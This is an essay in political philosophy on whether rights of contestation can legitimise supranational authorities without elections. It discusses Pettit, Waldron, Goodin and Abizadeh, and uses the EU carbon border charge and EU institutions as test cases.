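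Stephen Darwall, a moral philosopher, objects that this shows only that the skippers would be wise to do what A says. Someone may do better by following a brilliant financial adviser's every instruction, but that does not give the adviser a right to command them or grounds for complaint if they ignore her. Pettit treats legitimacy as more basic than authority, so a state has authority because its exercise of power is justified. He denies that good service could justify that exercise of power.

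On Raz's account, authority varies from person to person and from subject to subject, which makes his view less friendly to rulers than it first looks. A government may have authority over most people about which medicines are safe, but not over a pharmacologist who knows more than its advisers. Similarly, A would lack authority over a skipper who knew the local stocks better than it did. But she would need some way of showing that she knew better, and A does not hear appeals.

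## Whether contestation can do the work of elections

An appeal would let the skipper show that she knew the local fish stocks better than the ruler did, but it would give her no say in who ruled the fishery or what its policies were meant to achieve. Citizens of a democracy get such a say mainly by voting, and very few supranational bodies hold elections. Much therefore depends on how far a right to challenge decisions can make up for the lack of a vote.

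Pettit argues in *Republicanism* and in a later chapter, *Democracy, Electoral and Contestatory* (2000), that a democracy needs both elections and contestation. Even so, most of his critics think he gives contestation too large a role.

### Authors and editors

Suppose that 60 per cent of a town's voters speak one language and 40 per cent another, and that they always vote on those lines. Over ten votes about schools, roads and clinics, the larger group wins every time. In a second town, a different 60 per cent forms by chance on each issue. An average voter there wins six votes out of ten and has about a one in 10,000 chance of losing all ten. Every vote counts equally in both towns, and 60 per cent of voters get their way each time, so the towns can't be told apart by the result of a single vote. Proportional representation would do little for the minority in the first town, because its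 representatives would hold 40 per cent of the council seats and be outvoted there.

Northern Ireland came close to this between 1921 and 1972. The Ulster Unionist Party won every election to the regional parliament, and the one law nationalist members are famous for getting passed was a 1931 act to protect wild birds.

Pettit's remedy is to give people editorial as well as authorial control. *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (2002) distinguishes the two by the mistakes a government can make. It may overlook a policy that the community's shared reasons support, which Pettit calls a false negative, or adopt one that they do not support, a false positive. Elections help with the first mistake because candidates compete to find policies that people will vote for. They help much less with the second, since a majority can vote for its own sectional interest and well-connected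 insiders can get policies that serve theirs adopted unnoticed. Individuals and small groups therefore need to be able to challenge a decision and have a real chance of changing it.

Pettit thinks citizens can control a government in the three ways an editor controls a newspaper. Sometimes the editor rejects or amends an article. More often, writers anticipate objections and adjust their drafts. And when the editor leaves an article alone, it appears only because the editor let it through. If Pettit is right, the number of successful appeals is by itself a poor measure of how much control people have. A low number could mean that officials take care to avoid appeals, or that nobody thinks an appeal is worth the trouble.

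Editing would help the minority in the first town with some of its losses. If the council put every new clinic in the majority's districts, the minority could argue that this broke an accepted rule that services should follow need. It would have a weaker case against a theatre that only the majority wanted. And if no councillor ever proposed teaching in the minority's language, the minority would have no decision to challenge. Bohman's power to initiate deliberation is supposed to fill this gap. Pettit leaves the search for overlooked policies mainly to elections, but candidates who can win with the votes of the 60 per cent have little reason to look for policies that only the 40 per cent need.

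He has a partial answer in the work of the historian Oliver MacDonagh, who found that Victorian governments improved conditions in factories and on emigrant ships largely because they feared public outrage over reported abuses, and less because reformers were elected. Protest can evidently put new policies on the agenda. But it worked in these cases because the public widely sympathised with the victims, and a disliked minority cannot rely on such sympathy.

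### What an effective challenge needs

In *Republicanism*, Pettit sets three conditions for effective contestation. Contestation must have a basis in shared reasons, every significant group must have a way to voice objections, and there must be a forum that hears them and has to respond.

Pettit prefers decisions made by debate to those made by bargaining because contestation needs a shared basis. A group that loses a debate can still argue that the winning reasons were bad or do not support the decision, but one that loses a bargain because it had little to offer has no argument to make afterwards.

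This is also why he wants the people to exercise authorial control through representatives instead of frequent referendums. Three voters, for example, might have to decide whether to close a factory beside a river. Anna thinks the river is dangerously polluted but that this would not justify closing the factory. Ben thinks dangerous pollution would justify closure but that the river is safe. Carla thinks the river is dangerously polluted and that the factory should therefore close. Majorities believe that the river is dangerously polluted and that such pollution would justify closure, yet a majority votes against closure. Although each voter is consistent, the majority positions conflict, so a fisherman who wanted to challenge the result could find no coherent reasoning to attack. A legislature can notice such a conflict and revise one of its views, which an electorate of millions cannot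 easily do.

To give people a voice, Pettit wants the main groups in society to have a presence in the institutions that make and review decisions, and he wants channels for complaint such as courts, ombudsmen and social movements. The forum need not be public, because he thinks some complaints get a fairer hearing away from popular debate, provided that all sides have reason to trust whoever decides them. In the 2002 paper he makes this trust a separate precondition, along with enough openness for people to know what the government is doing and why.

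Northern Ireland shows why trust matters. The act of 1920 that created its parliament barred it from making laws that discriminated by religion, and the courts could strike down any that did. There was a shared standard and a forum, but hardly anyone used them, partly because many Catholics did not expect the courts to take their side.

*On the People's Terms* (2012) requires more than these three conditions. In 1997, Pettit had treated power as non-arbitrary largely because people could contest it. In the later book, people must also share equally in controlling the state, and control consists of both influence and direction. A passenger who grabs the steering wheel at random influences where a car goes but does not direct it. Similarly, voters and protesters may affect many decisions without moving policy towards anything they accept. Citizens need "equally accessible influence" that imposes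 "an equally acceptable direction" on government (quoted in Axtmann 2019, *Freedom and Political Form*). They give this direction slowly, by holding every government to common standards. Their control must also work whether or not the government is willing to go along with it.

An institution with an excellent appeals process could still fail this standard. Its appeals might correct individual errors without ever affecting its aims, or be open to everyone in theory but usable by only a few. The standard also sets requirements for elections. *Counter-Control & Republican Democracy* argues that Pettit overlooks some of these, and that equal influence would rule out certain electoral systems and require measures to lower the social and economic barriers to becoming a legislator.

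### Judges and equal votes

Courts are the most familiar editors, and two of the best-known objections concern them. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron sets out one in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006). He assumes a society with working elections and independent courts, where most people care about rights but disagree in good faith about what they are, as people do about abortion or hate speech. A legislature chosen by equal votes gives each person's opinion the same weight. If a court can overrule the legislature, the judges disagree too, and they also settle the matter by majority vote. When they divide five to four, one judge's opinion outweighs those of millions of citizens. In a passage quoted in *Democracy and Judicial Review*, Waldron says that this "disenfranchises ordinary citizens".

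Waldron thinks arguments about which institution reaches better decisions are inconclusive, and that arguments about fair procedure strongly favour legislatures. *In Defense of Judicial Review* disputes the first claim. It cites research showing that Americans' commitment to individual rights is ambivalent, and argues that courts may therefore protect rights better. If so, the United States may not be the kind of society Waldron assumes.

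Waldron's argument weakens Pettit's case less than one might expect. He points out that the people who lose a vote about a right need not be the people whose right is at stake. He is more worried when they are the same, and he accepts that his core argument may not hold where a majority is indifferent or hostile to a minority's rights. If the 60 per cent in the first town did not care what happened to the 40 per cent, Waldron could allow the town's judges to intervene.

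Richard Bellamy, a fellow republican, presses the objection further in *Political Constitutionalism* (2007). He argues that judges who can override equal votes hold the kind of uncontrolled power that republicans oppose. In his view, party competition already does much of the editing that Pettit wants, because a government has to keep a coalition together while its opponents look for supporters it has neglected. In the 60-40 town, the minority would win if it could attract slightly more than one in six of the majority's voters. Where loyalties are too fixed for that, Bellamy prefers political remedies such as power-sharing to judicial ones. Northern Ireland's later history gives him some support, since the 1998 settlement relied heavily on a shared executive and on votes that need support from both communities. But the settlement also strengthened legal protection for rights, which makes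 the effect of power-sharing hard to isolate.

Pettit can accept much of this. He already counts opposition parties among the people's editors, and in 2002 he left it to empirical research whether a country should have American-style judicial review. A court can make a legislature reconsider without having the last word, and contestation requires no more than that. In Britain, for example, judges can declare that an act of Parliament violates human rights, but the act stays in force unless Parliament changes it. *Dispersing Power within the State* discusses the general complaint that dividing power among many bodies stops the people from controlling the state, which Pettit also rejects.

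These replies answer Bellamy's objection as it applies to courts that can make a legislature reconsider, but they are less successful for courts whose rulings are final. A newspaper's owner can dismiss an editor who rejects every draft, but voters can hardly ever dismiss a constitutional judge.

### Taking decisions away from politicians

Pettit's editors include many officials besides judges. *Depoliticizing Democracy* (Pettit 2004) starts from the principle that nobody should judge their own cause. Politicians who draw electoral boundaries have an interest in where the lines go, so many countries leave the job to independent commissions. Pettit would add a body to review public spending that benefits marginal constituencies. He also suggests similar commissions for sentencing and the regulation of prostitution, where elections reward politicians for appealing to anger or moral disapproval.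 For example, in the 1988 American presidential campaign, George Bush attacked Michael Dukakis over Willie Horton, a murderer who had committed a rape after absconding while on weekend leave from a Massachusetts prison. The attack badly hurt Dukakis, even though the state's crime figures compared well with those elsewhere.

The political theorist Nadia Urbinati is a leading critic of this approach. In *Democracy Disfigured* (2014), she defends democracy as a contest of opinions in which everyone takes part as an equal, whether or not their opinions are wise. She objects to theories that treat partisan disagreement as a defect for impartial bodies to correct. In her view, these theories leave citizens mainly with a negative power to judge and block what others do, and weaken their part in deciding what to do.

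The objection is much stronger against some of Pettit's commissions than others. Nearly everyone can agree that constituencies should be about the same size and that no party should rig them, so a boundary commission mostly applies standards that people share. But people disagree about what prison is for. A sentencing commission that weighs the good and bad consequences of sentences takes a side against those who think serious criminals deserve long sentences whatever the consequences. If Pettit's test is that officials act on reasons everyone accepts, it gives a commission little guidance on questions where people accept different reasons.

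Axtmann also questions whom these officials represent. Pettit suggests that suitably chosen experts can represent people by deciding as those people would if they had the time and information. Axtmann thinks this lets experts decide in place of the people, and traces it to a republican tradition that runs from Cicero to the American founders and has always been wary of ordinary citizens. The kind master might also claim to choose what his slave would choose with better information, but republicans would not accept that as representation.

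Pettit replies that parliament writes the experts' brief, makes them publish their reasons and keeps ultimate control over them, though at arm's length. In a keynote handout for the Royal Society of New South Wales, Pettit (2024) keeps elections for the legislature and the executive, whose work covers every subject, and reserves appointment for bodies with a specific task. His defence of an unelected commission therefore requires an elected body above it.

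### Who can use an appeal

Urbinati worries that impartial bodies will displace politics, while John McCormick worries that they will not be impartial. In *Machiavellian Democracy* (2011) he argues that wealthy citizens are the chief danger to a republic and that Pettit gives much of the people's editorial power to judges and officials who come from, or move among, the same elite. Pettit and McCormick both admire the tribunes of ancient Rome, who could veto the acts of other magistrates. But the tribunes were plebeians, and the plebeians elected them every year. McCormick proposes a modern tribunate for the United States, made up of 51 ordinary citizens chosen by lot for one year. The rich and people who have held high office would be ineligible. Each year the tribunes could veto one act of Congress, one executive order and one Supreme Court decision.

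Elites can benefit more than others from an appeal body without corrupting it. Suppose a safety rule would cost each of ten companies 5 million dollars and be worth 2 dollars to each of 50 million consumers. The rule would do twice as much good as harm. Every company has reason to hire lawyers and appeal if the regulator adopts the rule, but no consumer will go to court over 2 dollars if the regulator rejects it. Over time, a regulator that wants to avoid appeals will learn to avoid rules that companies oppose. In the 2004 paper, Pettit uses this imbalance to explain why lobbies distort elected government, and it distorts contestation in the same way. Axtmann adds that in existing democracies the affluent and well educated take part in politics more than others do.

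Pettit replies in part that people seldom have to contest decisions alone. Environmental and consumer groups can bring cases that no individual would, and they depend on public support for their money and members. Pettit also wants governments to test opinion by having random samples of citizens discuss an issue before giving their views, and the 2024 handout lists citizens' assemblies among the institutions of a democracy. These proposals go partway towards McCormick's position, but an assembly that only advises is much weaker than a tribunate with a veto. White (2014), who draws on both men's theories, concludes that capitalist democracies need robust institutions to guard against a constant risk of oligarchy.

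The size of a supranational jurisdiction may reduce or increase the risk that industry captures its regulators. Pettit cites the political scientist Giandomenico Majone, who argued that European regulators deal with so many firms that no single firm or industry is likely to capture them. But consumers are also spread over many countries, and they find it harder to organise than ten companies do.

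### Where there is no electorate

Waldron and Bellamy would give an elected legislature the final say, and Pettit relies on one to supervise the commissions he proposes. No comparable body has authority over the IMF or the Security Council.

Pettit was nevertheless optimistic about international bodies in 2002. He admitted they look alarming to anyone who equates democracy with elections. Joining one may even resemble signing a slave contract, because leaving is so hard. But he thought other arrangements could do most of what elections do at home. Governments have their own reasons to seek cooperation that benefits them, and limited terms keep a clique of officials from entrenching itself. The conditions for contestation might even be easier to meet than inside a state. Governments are few and powerful compared with individual citizens, so they can give an agency a clear brief, insist that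 it publish its reasons and set up impartial hearings.

Pettit limited this claim to institutions that no country or group of countries dominates, and his later work on the imbalance problem suggests that this excludes many of them. The argument also depends on elected governments at almost every step. He expects a government to defend its citizens against an agency because the opposition and the press will embarrass it if it does not. He therefore gives good reason to think that an agency backed by elected governments needs no elections of its own, but he does not show that it could do without those governments.

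Pettit's main example fits this reading. Until the 1990s, Tasmania criminalized sex between men, apparently with the support of most of its voters. Nicholas Toonen, a gay activist, complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which found in 1994 that the law violated a treaty Australia had signed. The Australian parliament then passed a law to override Tasmania's, and Tasmania repealed its own in 1997. As Pettit says, a minority that could not win at home had found an editor abroad. But the committee could not enforce its finding, and the challenge succeeded because an elected parliament acted on it.

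Suppose instead that several dictators set up an agency to manage a shared river, staff it with honest officials and give it an excellent appeal panel. A farmer who gets too little water can have the decision reversed, but the panel judges decisions against a brief that the dictators wrote and can rewrite. The farmer is like a slave whose master runs a fair complaints procedure under his own rules. On Pettit's democratic reading, the agency's power is still arbitrary, because the farmer can influence particular decisions but has no share in setting the agency's overall direction. Editorial control alone would reduce the harm the agency could do without making it legitimate.

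An institution with good appeals but no elections may be less than halfway to legitimacy. In *Political realism meets civic republicanism*, Pettit (2017) warns against the second-best fallacy of assuming that an arrangement that looks closer to an ideal must serve the ideal's purpose better, when it may serve it worse. Appeals and elections are particularly hard to separate. In the 2024 handout, Pettit allows that open elections may not select the best people, but says they commit everyone to the freedoms that contestation needs. A party cannot compete for office unless its members can speak, organise and criticise the government, and the same freedoms protect people who never run for office. An unelected authority that wanted to restrict its critics would have less to stop it.

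Relying on elected governments does little for people who do not have one. China's government represents about 1.4 billion people in the World Trade Organization and faces no competitive election at home. A direct right to challenge international decisions might be the only control its citizens could have over those decisions. That is a good reason to offer them this right, regardless of who else is entitled to it, although it would leave them in the farmer's position.

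How much an appeal can achieve also depends on how precisely an agency's task is defined. The Universal Postal Union sets rules for exchanging international mail. Governments have defined its purpose fairly precisely, so someone with a complaint can argue that a decision does not serve that purpose. Under the UN Charter, by contrast, the Security Council decides for itself what counts as a threat to peace, so someone trying to show that it had exceeded its mandate would find very little in the mandate to cite.

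## Who may contest a supranational authority

A precise mandate gives complainants something to cite, but someone must still decide whose complaints to hear. In law, standing is the right to bring a challenge. It is a narrower matter than Pettit's membership problem, which concerns who should share in controlling an international agency, but the two are hard to separate when a challenge is the only control people have.

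Democratic theorists usually start from one of two principles. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Under the all-subjected principle, everyone whom it binds or coerces should. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, note that adopting the all-affected principle requires settling whether all interests count or only especially significant ones, and whether a decision has to affect people actually, probably or just possibly. The all-subjected principle can cover people who have a legal duty to obey, or people against whom an authority uses or threatens force. These are mostly the same people, but a secret order to detain someone coerces him without giving him a legal duty to obey.

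### A charge on imported steel

Heavy industry in the European Union must pay for much of the carbon dioxide it emits. To stop production from moving to places where emitting is free, the EU now puts a matching charge on imports of steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. *Regulation (EU) 2023/956 establishing a carbon border adjustment mechanism* requires any firm that imports more than a set weight of most of these goods in a year to obtain authorisation, declare the emissions from making them and buy certificates to cover those emissions. The charge already applies to goods imported in 2026, and the International Carbon Action Partnership gives 30 September 2027 as the first deadline for handing in certificates.

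Take an importer in Rotterdam who buys Indian steel, a worker at the Indian mill, the Indian government, and a farmer in Bangladesh whose fields are turning salty as the sea rises.

| | Affected | Legally bound | Coerced | What they can do now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importer | Yes | Yes | Yes, by penalties | Vote in EU elections; challenge officials' decisions in court |
| Steelworker | Yes, if orders fall | No | Probably not | Press her employer or her government |
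| Indian government | Yes | No | Not by force, though it faces economic pressure | Negotiate, go to the World Trade Organization, or tax carbon itself |
| Farmer | Yes, though one charge changes little | No | No | Press her government or support an association |

The importer can do the most to contest the charge. If a national authority revokes her authorisation, she can go to a national court, which can ask the EU's Court of Justice whether the charge itself is lawful. An EU government can challenge the whole law directly. Poland did so in August 2023, according to the Council of the European Union's *Case brought before the Court of Justice* (2023).

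A foreign government has to contest the charge elsewhere, and Russia began the first WTO case against it in May 2025, as S&P Global's *Russia targets EU carbon policies in WTO showdown* (2025) reported. The EU refused to hold consultations. Its diplomats said that Russia could not expect to rely on WTO rules for better access to the EU market while it waged war on Ukraine, according to the EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026*. They blocked Russia's first request for a panel of judges, but a second request succeeds automatically, as dpa-AFX's *WTO prüft Russlands Vorwürfe gegen EU-Handelsregeln* (2026) explains, and the WTO set up the panel on 25 September 2026. Bangkokbiznews (2026) reported that Thailand and 17 other countries and economies reserved the right to take part as third parties. A ruling against the EU might not change much for Russia, because the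 EU says it has suspended its WTO obligations towards that country.

The panel will also judge the charge mainly by trade law, though the best objection may come from climate law. *The International Law Reading of the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* finds the charge broadly compatible with WTO rules but argues that the EU has neglected the climate law principle that countries have common but differentiated responsibilities. It recommends different treatment for the least developed countries.

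The farmer has the least chance of a hearing in Europe. In 2021 the Court of Justice turned away families from Kenya, Fiji and several EU countries who argued that the EU's climate targets were too weak. The court reasoned that climate change affects everyone in one way or another, so it did not single these families out as the treaty requires. Two environmental groups instead asked the European Commission to review its division of emission allowances among member states, and lost their case in September 2026. According to the General Court of the European Union's *Greenhouse gas emission allocations* (2026), their real complaint was about targets that the legislature had set and the Commission had no power to change.

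### Goodin's expanding electorate

Under the all-affected principle, the court's reasoning is backwards, since a harm that reaches everyone should give everyone a say. The political theorist Robert Goodin argues that the principle would give everyone a say in nearly every decision. His argument in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) starts from the fact that a decision cannot be made democratically until someone has settled who may take part.

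The EU's latest changes to the charge show the difficulty. On 1 December 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament provisionally agreed to add 417 products made largely of steel or aluminium from 2028. Suppose only people whom the decision actually affects may help make it. An Indian manufacturer of steel brackets would then have a say if brackets were on the list, but the negotiators are still deciding what goes on the list. It seems better to include everyone whom any of the options might affect, so that makers of all the products under discussion have a say. But this leaves out people affected by the choice of which options to discuss. The EU might have paid for cleaner steel mills in poor countries instead, and people who would have worked in those mills lost something when nobody proposed it. If the principle covers everyone whom any decision on any possible agenda might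 affect, it covers practically everybody.

Goodin accepts, as an ideal, that virtually everyone everywhere should have a vote on virtually everything. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees that this expansive reading of the principle is the only coherent one, but points out that the principle then cannot draw boundaries between electorates, which is what people wanted it for. The paper also questions whether rights based on interests have to be equal, since people's interests in a decision are seldom equal.

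Unequal votes might make the large electorate more reasonable. Angell and Huseby defend weighting each person's vote by how much the decision affects her. Suppose a charge would cost 10,000 steelworkers 2,000 euros a year each and save 10 million Europeans one euro each. The Europeans would win by a thousand to one with equal votes, but the workers would win by two to one with weighted votes, which seems fairer. But if money measures the stakes, a shareholder who stands to lose 10 million euros has as many votes as 5,000 workers. Someone would have to decide how much a job matters compared with a dividend, and that person would often decide the result.

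Another reply gives affected outsiders a right to challenge decisions but no vote on them. This makes Goodin's conclusion much easier to accept. A challenger must point to a particular harm and does not decide the outcome, so the EU could let anyone in the world object without holding a world election. The steelworker might show, for instance, that officials had overstated her mill's emissions. She would still have no say in whether there should be a charge, which is the same weakness that appeals have inside a state.

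### Abizadeh and Miller on borders

The all-subjected principle looks easier to limit. The importer is the only one of the four to whom it clearly gives a say. But it also exposes a problem, because from January 2027 the charge will apply to imports into Norway and Iceland, according to The Brussels Times' *Iceland, Norway align with EU's carbon border policy, expanding impact zone* (2026). An importer in Oslo will then have the same duties as the one in Rotterdam, but no vote in European Parliament elections.

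Yet laws often bind people who cannot vote on them. American law, for example, forbids counterfeiting dollars anywhere in the world. Goodin notes that including everyone whom laws bind would bring in foreigners. Arash Abizadeh makes a similar argument about borders in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008), deliberately using the narrower principle because he thinks it is enough. Democrats believe that a state must justify its coercion to everyone it coerces, through political processes in which those people can take part. Border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens, through guards, fences, detention and deportation. Abizadeh concludes that the state owes foreigners a part in deciding how it controls its border.

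Borders could still be closed if citizens and foreigners agreed to close them, or to let each state decide for itself. But they have hardly any institutions in which to agree, so Abizadeh concludes that present border controls lack democratic legitimacy. The usual objection is that a people has a right to govern itself, including a right to choose its members. He replies that this assumes an answer to the disputed question of who the people are. A vote cannot settle that question, since someone would first have to decide who may vote. Having many states instead of one is often defended on the ground that people can then flee a tyrant. He argues that this defence counts against closed borders, because people can flee only if another state lets them in.

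David Miller, a political theorist who defends states' control over immigration, denies the premise about coercion. His *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010) distinguishes coercion from prevention. As Mendoza (2020) explains in *Crimmigration and the Ethics of Migration*, Miller thinks that a state that keeps someone out prevents her from doing one specific thing and leaves her other options open. That may restrict her freedom, but it need not undermine her autonomy, so it gives her no claim to a democratic say. In one of his examples, Jane tells Peter that she will not go with him if he chooses a certain Thai restaurant. Peter can no longer have dinner with Jane there, but she has hardly coerced him.

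Abizadeh (2010), in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, changes the example so that Jane threatens to kill or imprison Peter if he goes. She has plainly coerced him, even though he can still eat anywhere else. Abizadeh adds a happy servant whose enlightened master gives him plenty of good options but would have him beaten if he tried to leave. The case is nearly the same as that of the kind master, and Abizadeh remarks that the independence the servant lacks closely mirrors non-domination. He also notes that many ordinary laws, such as those against murder and trespass, only prevent particular actions. If prevention needed no democratic justification, citizens would have no claim to a say in those laws.

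Abizadeh seems right that threats of force coerce people even when they have other options, but it is less clear that everyone who is coerced should get a vote. Canada's law against murder threatens anyone who might commit murder there, and few people would conclude that the whole world should vote on it. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* (2021) proposes that a state owes democratic justification only to people subject to its coercion involuntarily and indefinitely. A tourist in Toronto would not qualify. Someone whom Canada has refused entry for years might be owed a say about its border, but not about its schools.

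Miller's point about other options also weakens as governments cooperate. Sandven (2021), in *The Legitimacy of Border Control*, describes how rich states now screen people far from their own territory and coordinate their controls. The EU's border agency, Frontex, began in 2005 with a small budget and narrow tasks and has since gained its own corps of guards. If one country turns a person away, she may try another, but countries acting together can close most of the places she could realistically go. Sandven argues that such states dominate vulnerable migrants and that supranational rules could restrain them without destroying self-government.

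*Republicanism and the legitimacy of state border controls* (2023) is more cautious. It finds that non-domination supports keeping border controls about as strongly as it supports removing them, except that states must admit refugees and let every migrant contest decisions about her own admission. This leaves most non-citizens with editorial control over their own cases. An applicant rejected under a points system could prove that officials had miscounted her points, but she could not change what earns points.

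The exchange gives the steelworker less support, because Abizadeh's argument depends on force against people, and customs officers would stop the steel, not her. Any complaint she has about the charge must rest on something other than that kind of coercion.

### Exposure to uncontrolled power

Republicans would ask whether she is subject to a power to interfere that she has no share in controlling. The EU does intend to change what happens at her mill, since one purpose of the charge is to encourage cleaner production abroad, according to EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026). Whether this amounts to interference depends on what else the mill could do, as it does for a borrower with only one available lender. A mill that sends 5 per cent of its steel to Europe can refuse Europe's terms, but a mill built to supply European carmakers probably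 cannot. Workers at the second mill therefore have a stronger claim to contest the charge than workers at the first, although it binds neither group.

The Indian government can reduce the charge by adopting its own carbon price. *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas 2026) reports that the EU will deduct carbon prices that producers have paid abroad, and that its rules expressly include Turkey's carbon market. If the charge on a tonne of steel were 150 euros and India had already collected 50, the importer would owe 100. The deduction is sensible climate policy and keeps some of the money in India, but India gets it by doing what the EU wants, under rules the EU wrote. India would have some control if it helped decide which foreign carbon prices count.

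People can also be exposed to power before it affects them. Until the December 2026 deal, the maker of steel brackets paid nothing and had no obligations, but the EU could add brackets to the list whenever its legislators chose. EUbusiness puts the annual value of imports under the charge at 111 billion euros before the extension and 265 billion after it. Under a principle that required an actual effect, the manufacturer would have gained a say too late.

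The "possibly affected" version would include her in time, along with everyone else on earth. Non-domination is narrower because it concerns powers that somebody already holds. The EU's power to charge for access to its market exists before the EU decides how to use it, so one can identify the people exposed to it without first knowing the decision or the agenda, which avoids Goodin's circle. The group is still very large, but it excludes people who have no dealings with the European market, and those who can easily sell elsewhere have a weaker claim.

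Control over the charge matters as much as exposure to it. The importers in Rotterdam and Oslo have identical duties, but the one in Rotterdam helps to elect the people who set them. If the charge ruins her, she can more easily call it tough luck. Norway accepted the charge through a joint committee, which gives the importer in Oslo some indirect control, though how much depends on whether Norway could realistically have refused. Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026) reports that the EU's provisional deal of December 2026 would allow temporary exemptions from the charge when serious and unforeseen circumstances would harm the EU's internal market. Hardship in an Indian steel town would not by itself meet that condition.

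The farmer in Bangladesh has a weaker claim to contest Europe's climate policy under non-domination than under the all-affected principle. Europe's emissions are only part of what is raising the sea, and nobody in Brussels could flood her fields or spare them at will. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, explains the principle's appeal by saying that people without a say are likely to face forces over which they have little or no control. This resembles the republican concern with domination, but rising seas are not an agent. Gädeke might say that the farmer suffers systemic domination under rules she cannot change. Someone who rejects that view can still think the harm entitles her to a hearing, and it would be odd if the steelworker could contest the policy and she could not. Non-domination is a good guide to who should share control of a power, but it seems too narrow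 to be the only test of who may complain about that power's effects.

### Speaking for people who cannot contest

Neither the farmer nor the steelworker is likely to bring a case herself. A government is the obvious body to represent them, but its citizens want different things. Indian steelworkers might want a lower charge, while Indian farmers who suffer from heat and drought might want every large economy to adopt one. Their government can take only one position at the WTO, though both groups can at least vote against that government afterwards.

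Russian steelworkers have no such control, yet their government is bringing the case. The EU had good reason to object to that government, but its refusal to consult with Russia also closed a channel for workers who had little say in the war. If the panel found the charge discriminatory and the EU rewrote it, exporters in many countries could still benefit, whatever Russia's motives.

Some people have no functioning government, or have two that claim to represent them. After the Taliban seized Kabul in 2021 without Afghans' consent, the UN put off deciding who should hold Afghanistan's seat, and a diplomat of the fallen republic kept it. Pettit wants the international order to help such people acquire a state that answers to them. That could take decades, and in the meantime they have a particularly good claim to contest decisions directly or through associations, since no one else can credibly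 do it for them.

Unlike governments, associations can take up a single interest and press it hard, but the people they speak for rarely choose them. Nobody in Bangladesh or elsewhere elected the two groups that lost in the General Court. This matters less when an association only raises objections, because an objection decides nothing and others can contradict it. It matters much more if an association can settle a case on other people's behalf. A group that accepted money to drop a complaint about a dam would exercise power over the villagers it spoke for, who should be able to reject the settlement or replace the group. An authority should also avoid giving one association the exclusive right to speak for them.

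Future generations cannot take part in decisions now, even by choosing a representative or contradicting one. This is a problem for the all-affected principle if climate policy affects them enormously, as most people assume. Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that we cannot affect people who live several generations from now. One argument for this claim, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous, is that a large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children. After a century or two, it will have produced different people, who cannot say that it made them worse off than they would otherwise have been. If Tännsjö is right, the principle does not require including future people, but it also gives them no claim in climate policy, which may be a worse problem.

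Non-domination does not fit future generations easily either. People now alive have enormous uncontrolled power over the conditions in which later people will live, but people who do not yet exist cannot fear them or try to please them. The usual practical proposal is a guardian who acts on behalf of future generations. In 1993 the Supreme Court of the Philippines let a group of children sue over logging licences on behalf of generations yet unborn. Hungary went further in 2008 by appointing a parliamentary commissioner for future generations, who could investigate complaints and intervene in environmental cases. From 2012 a new law merged the office into that of the general ombudsman, with a deputy responsible for future generations. Such a guardian can make present voters listen, but stays in office only as long as those voters' representatives allow it.

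## The European Union as a test case

Contestation should be most likely to keep a supranational authority under control in the European Union, which offers more places to take a complaint than any other body above the state. A right to complain is of little use without such places. The EU's laws bind about 450 million people in 27 countries, and it has an elected parliament, courts that can strike down its laws, and a procedure for leaving.

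### Making and challenging an EU law

The European Commission, the Union's executive, has one member from each country and an almost exclusive right to propose legislation. The European Parliament and the Council must then agree on the text. Voters elect the Parliament's 720 members every five years, and the Council consists of one minister from each government. A proposal usually passes the Council if at least 15 of the 27 governments support it and they represent at least 65 per cent of the Union's population. Tax and most foreign policy decisions require unanimity in the Council. National courts must apply EU law even where it conflicts with national law.

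| | Before the law passes | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A government | Vote against it, or veto it where the rule is unanimity | Ask the Court of Justice to annul it; leave the Union |
| A national parliament | Press its own minister; object that the Union need not act | Have its government take that objection to the Court |
| The European Parliament | Amend or reject it | Ask the Court to annul it; dismiss the Commission by a two-thirds vote |
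| A person | Vote, lobby, or answer a Commission consultation | Sue directly in a few cases; challenge it through a national court; petition the Parliament; complain to the Ombudsman about officials; join a million others in asking for a new law |

It is easier to stop a new law by these routes than to repeal an old one, because the wide agreement that protects people from new laws they would reject is also needed for repeal. Scharpf (2009) points out in *Legitimacy in the multilevel European polity* that a law stays in force, however many people have changed their minds, if the Commission declines to propose a change or a few governments object. Four governments are enough if they represent more than 35 per cent of the population. Germany, France, Belgium and Austria could therefore keep a law that the other 23 wanted to repeal. If the Court has derived a rule from the treaties, reversing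 it may require all 27 countries to amend them.

### Is anyone in opposition?

Scholars have argued for decades about whether the Union has a democratic deficit. Moravcsik argues in *In Defence of the ‘Democratic Deficit’* that critics hold it to a standard no actual democracy meets. Much of the Union's work, such as central banking and technical regulation, is work that countries also give to unelected bodies at home. The Union spends only about 1 per cent of its members' income, and elected governments can check it at nearly every stage.

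In *Why There is a Democratic Deficit in the EU*, Follesdal and Hix accept many of these arguments, but say that a democracy also needs rival leaders who compete for office and argue over the direction of policy. They think even a minimal theory of democracy must include this competition, and they find it missing in the EU. A Spaniard who dislikes Spain's economic policy can vote for the opposition, but if she dislikes the EU's, she has no alternative government to vote for and may conclude that the EU itself is the problem. Her silence would not show that she is content, since people often work out what they want from government by listening to parties disagree.

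Some competition for the Union's leadership has since developed. In 2014 the main European parties named candidates for president of the Commission, and the member governments appointed the one whose party had come first. But in 2019 they passed over all the candidates and chose Ursula von der Leyen, who had not been a candidate. When her opponents in the Parliament tried to dismiss her Commission in July 2025, they lost by 360 votes to 175. The Union's leaders therefore face public opposition, which is useful for contestation, but voters still cannot replace them with a rival team.

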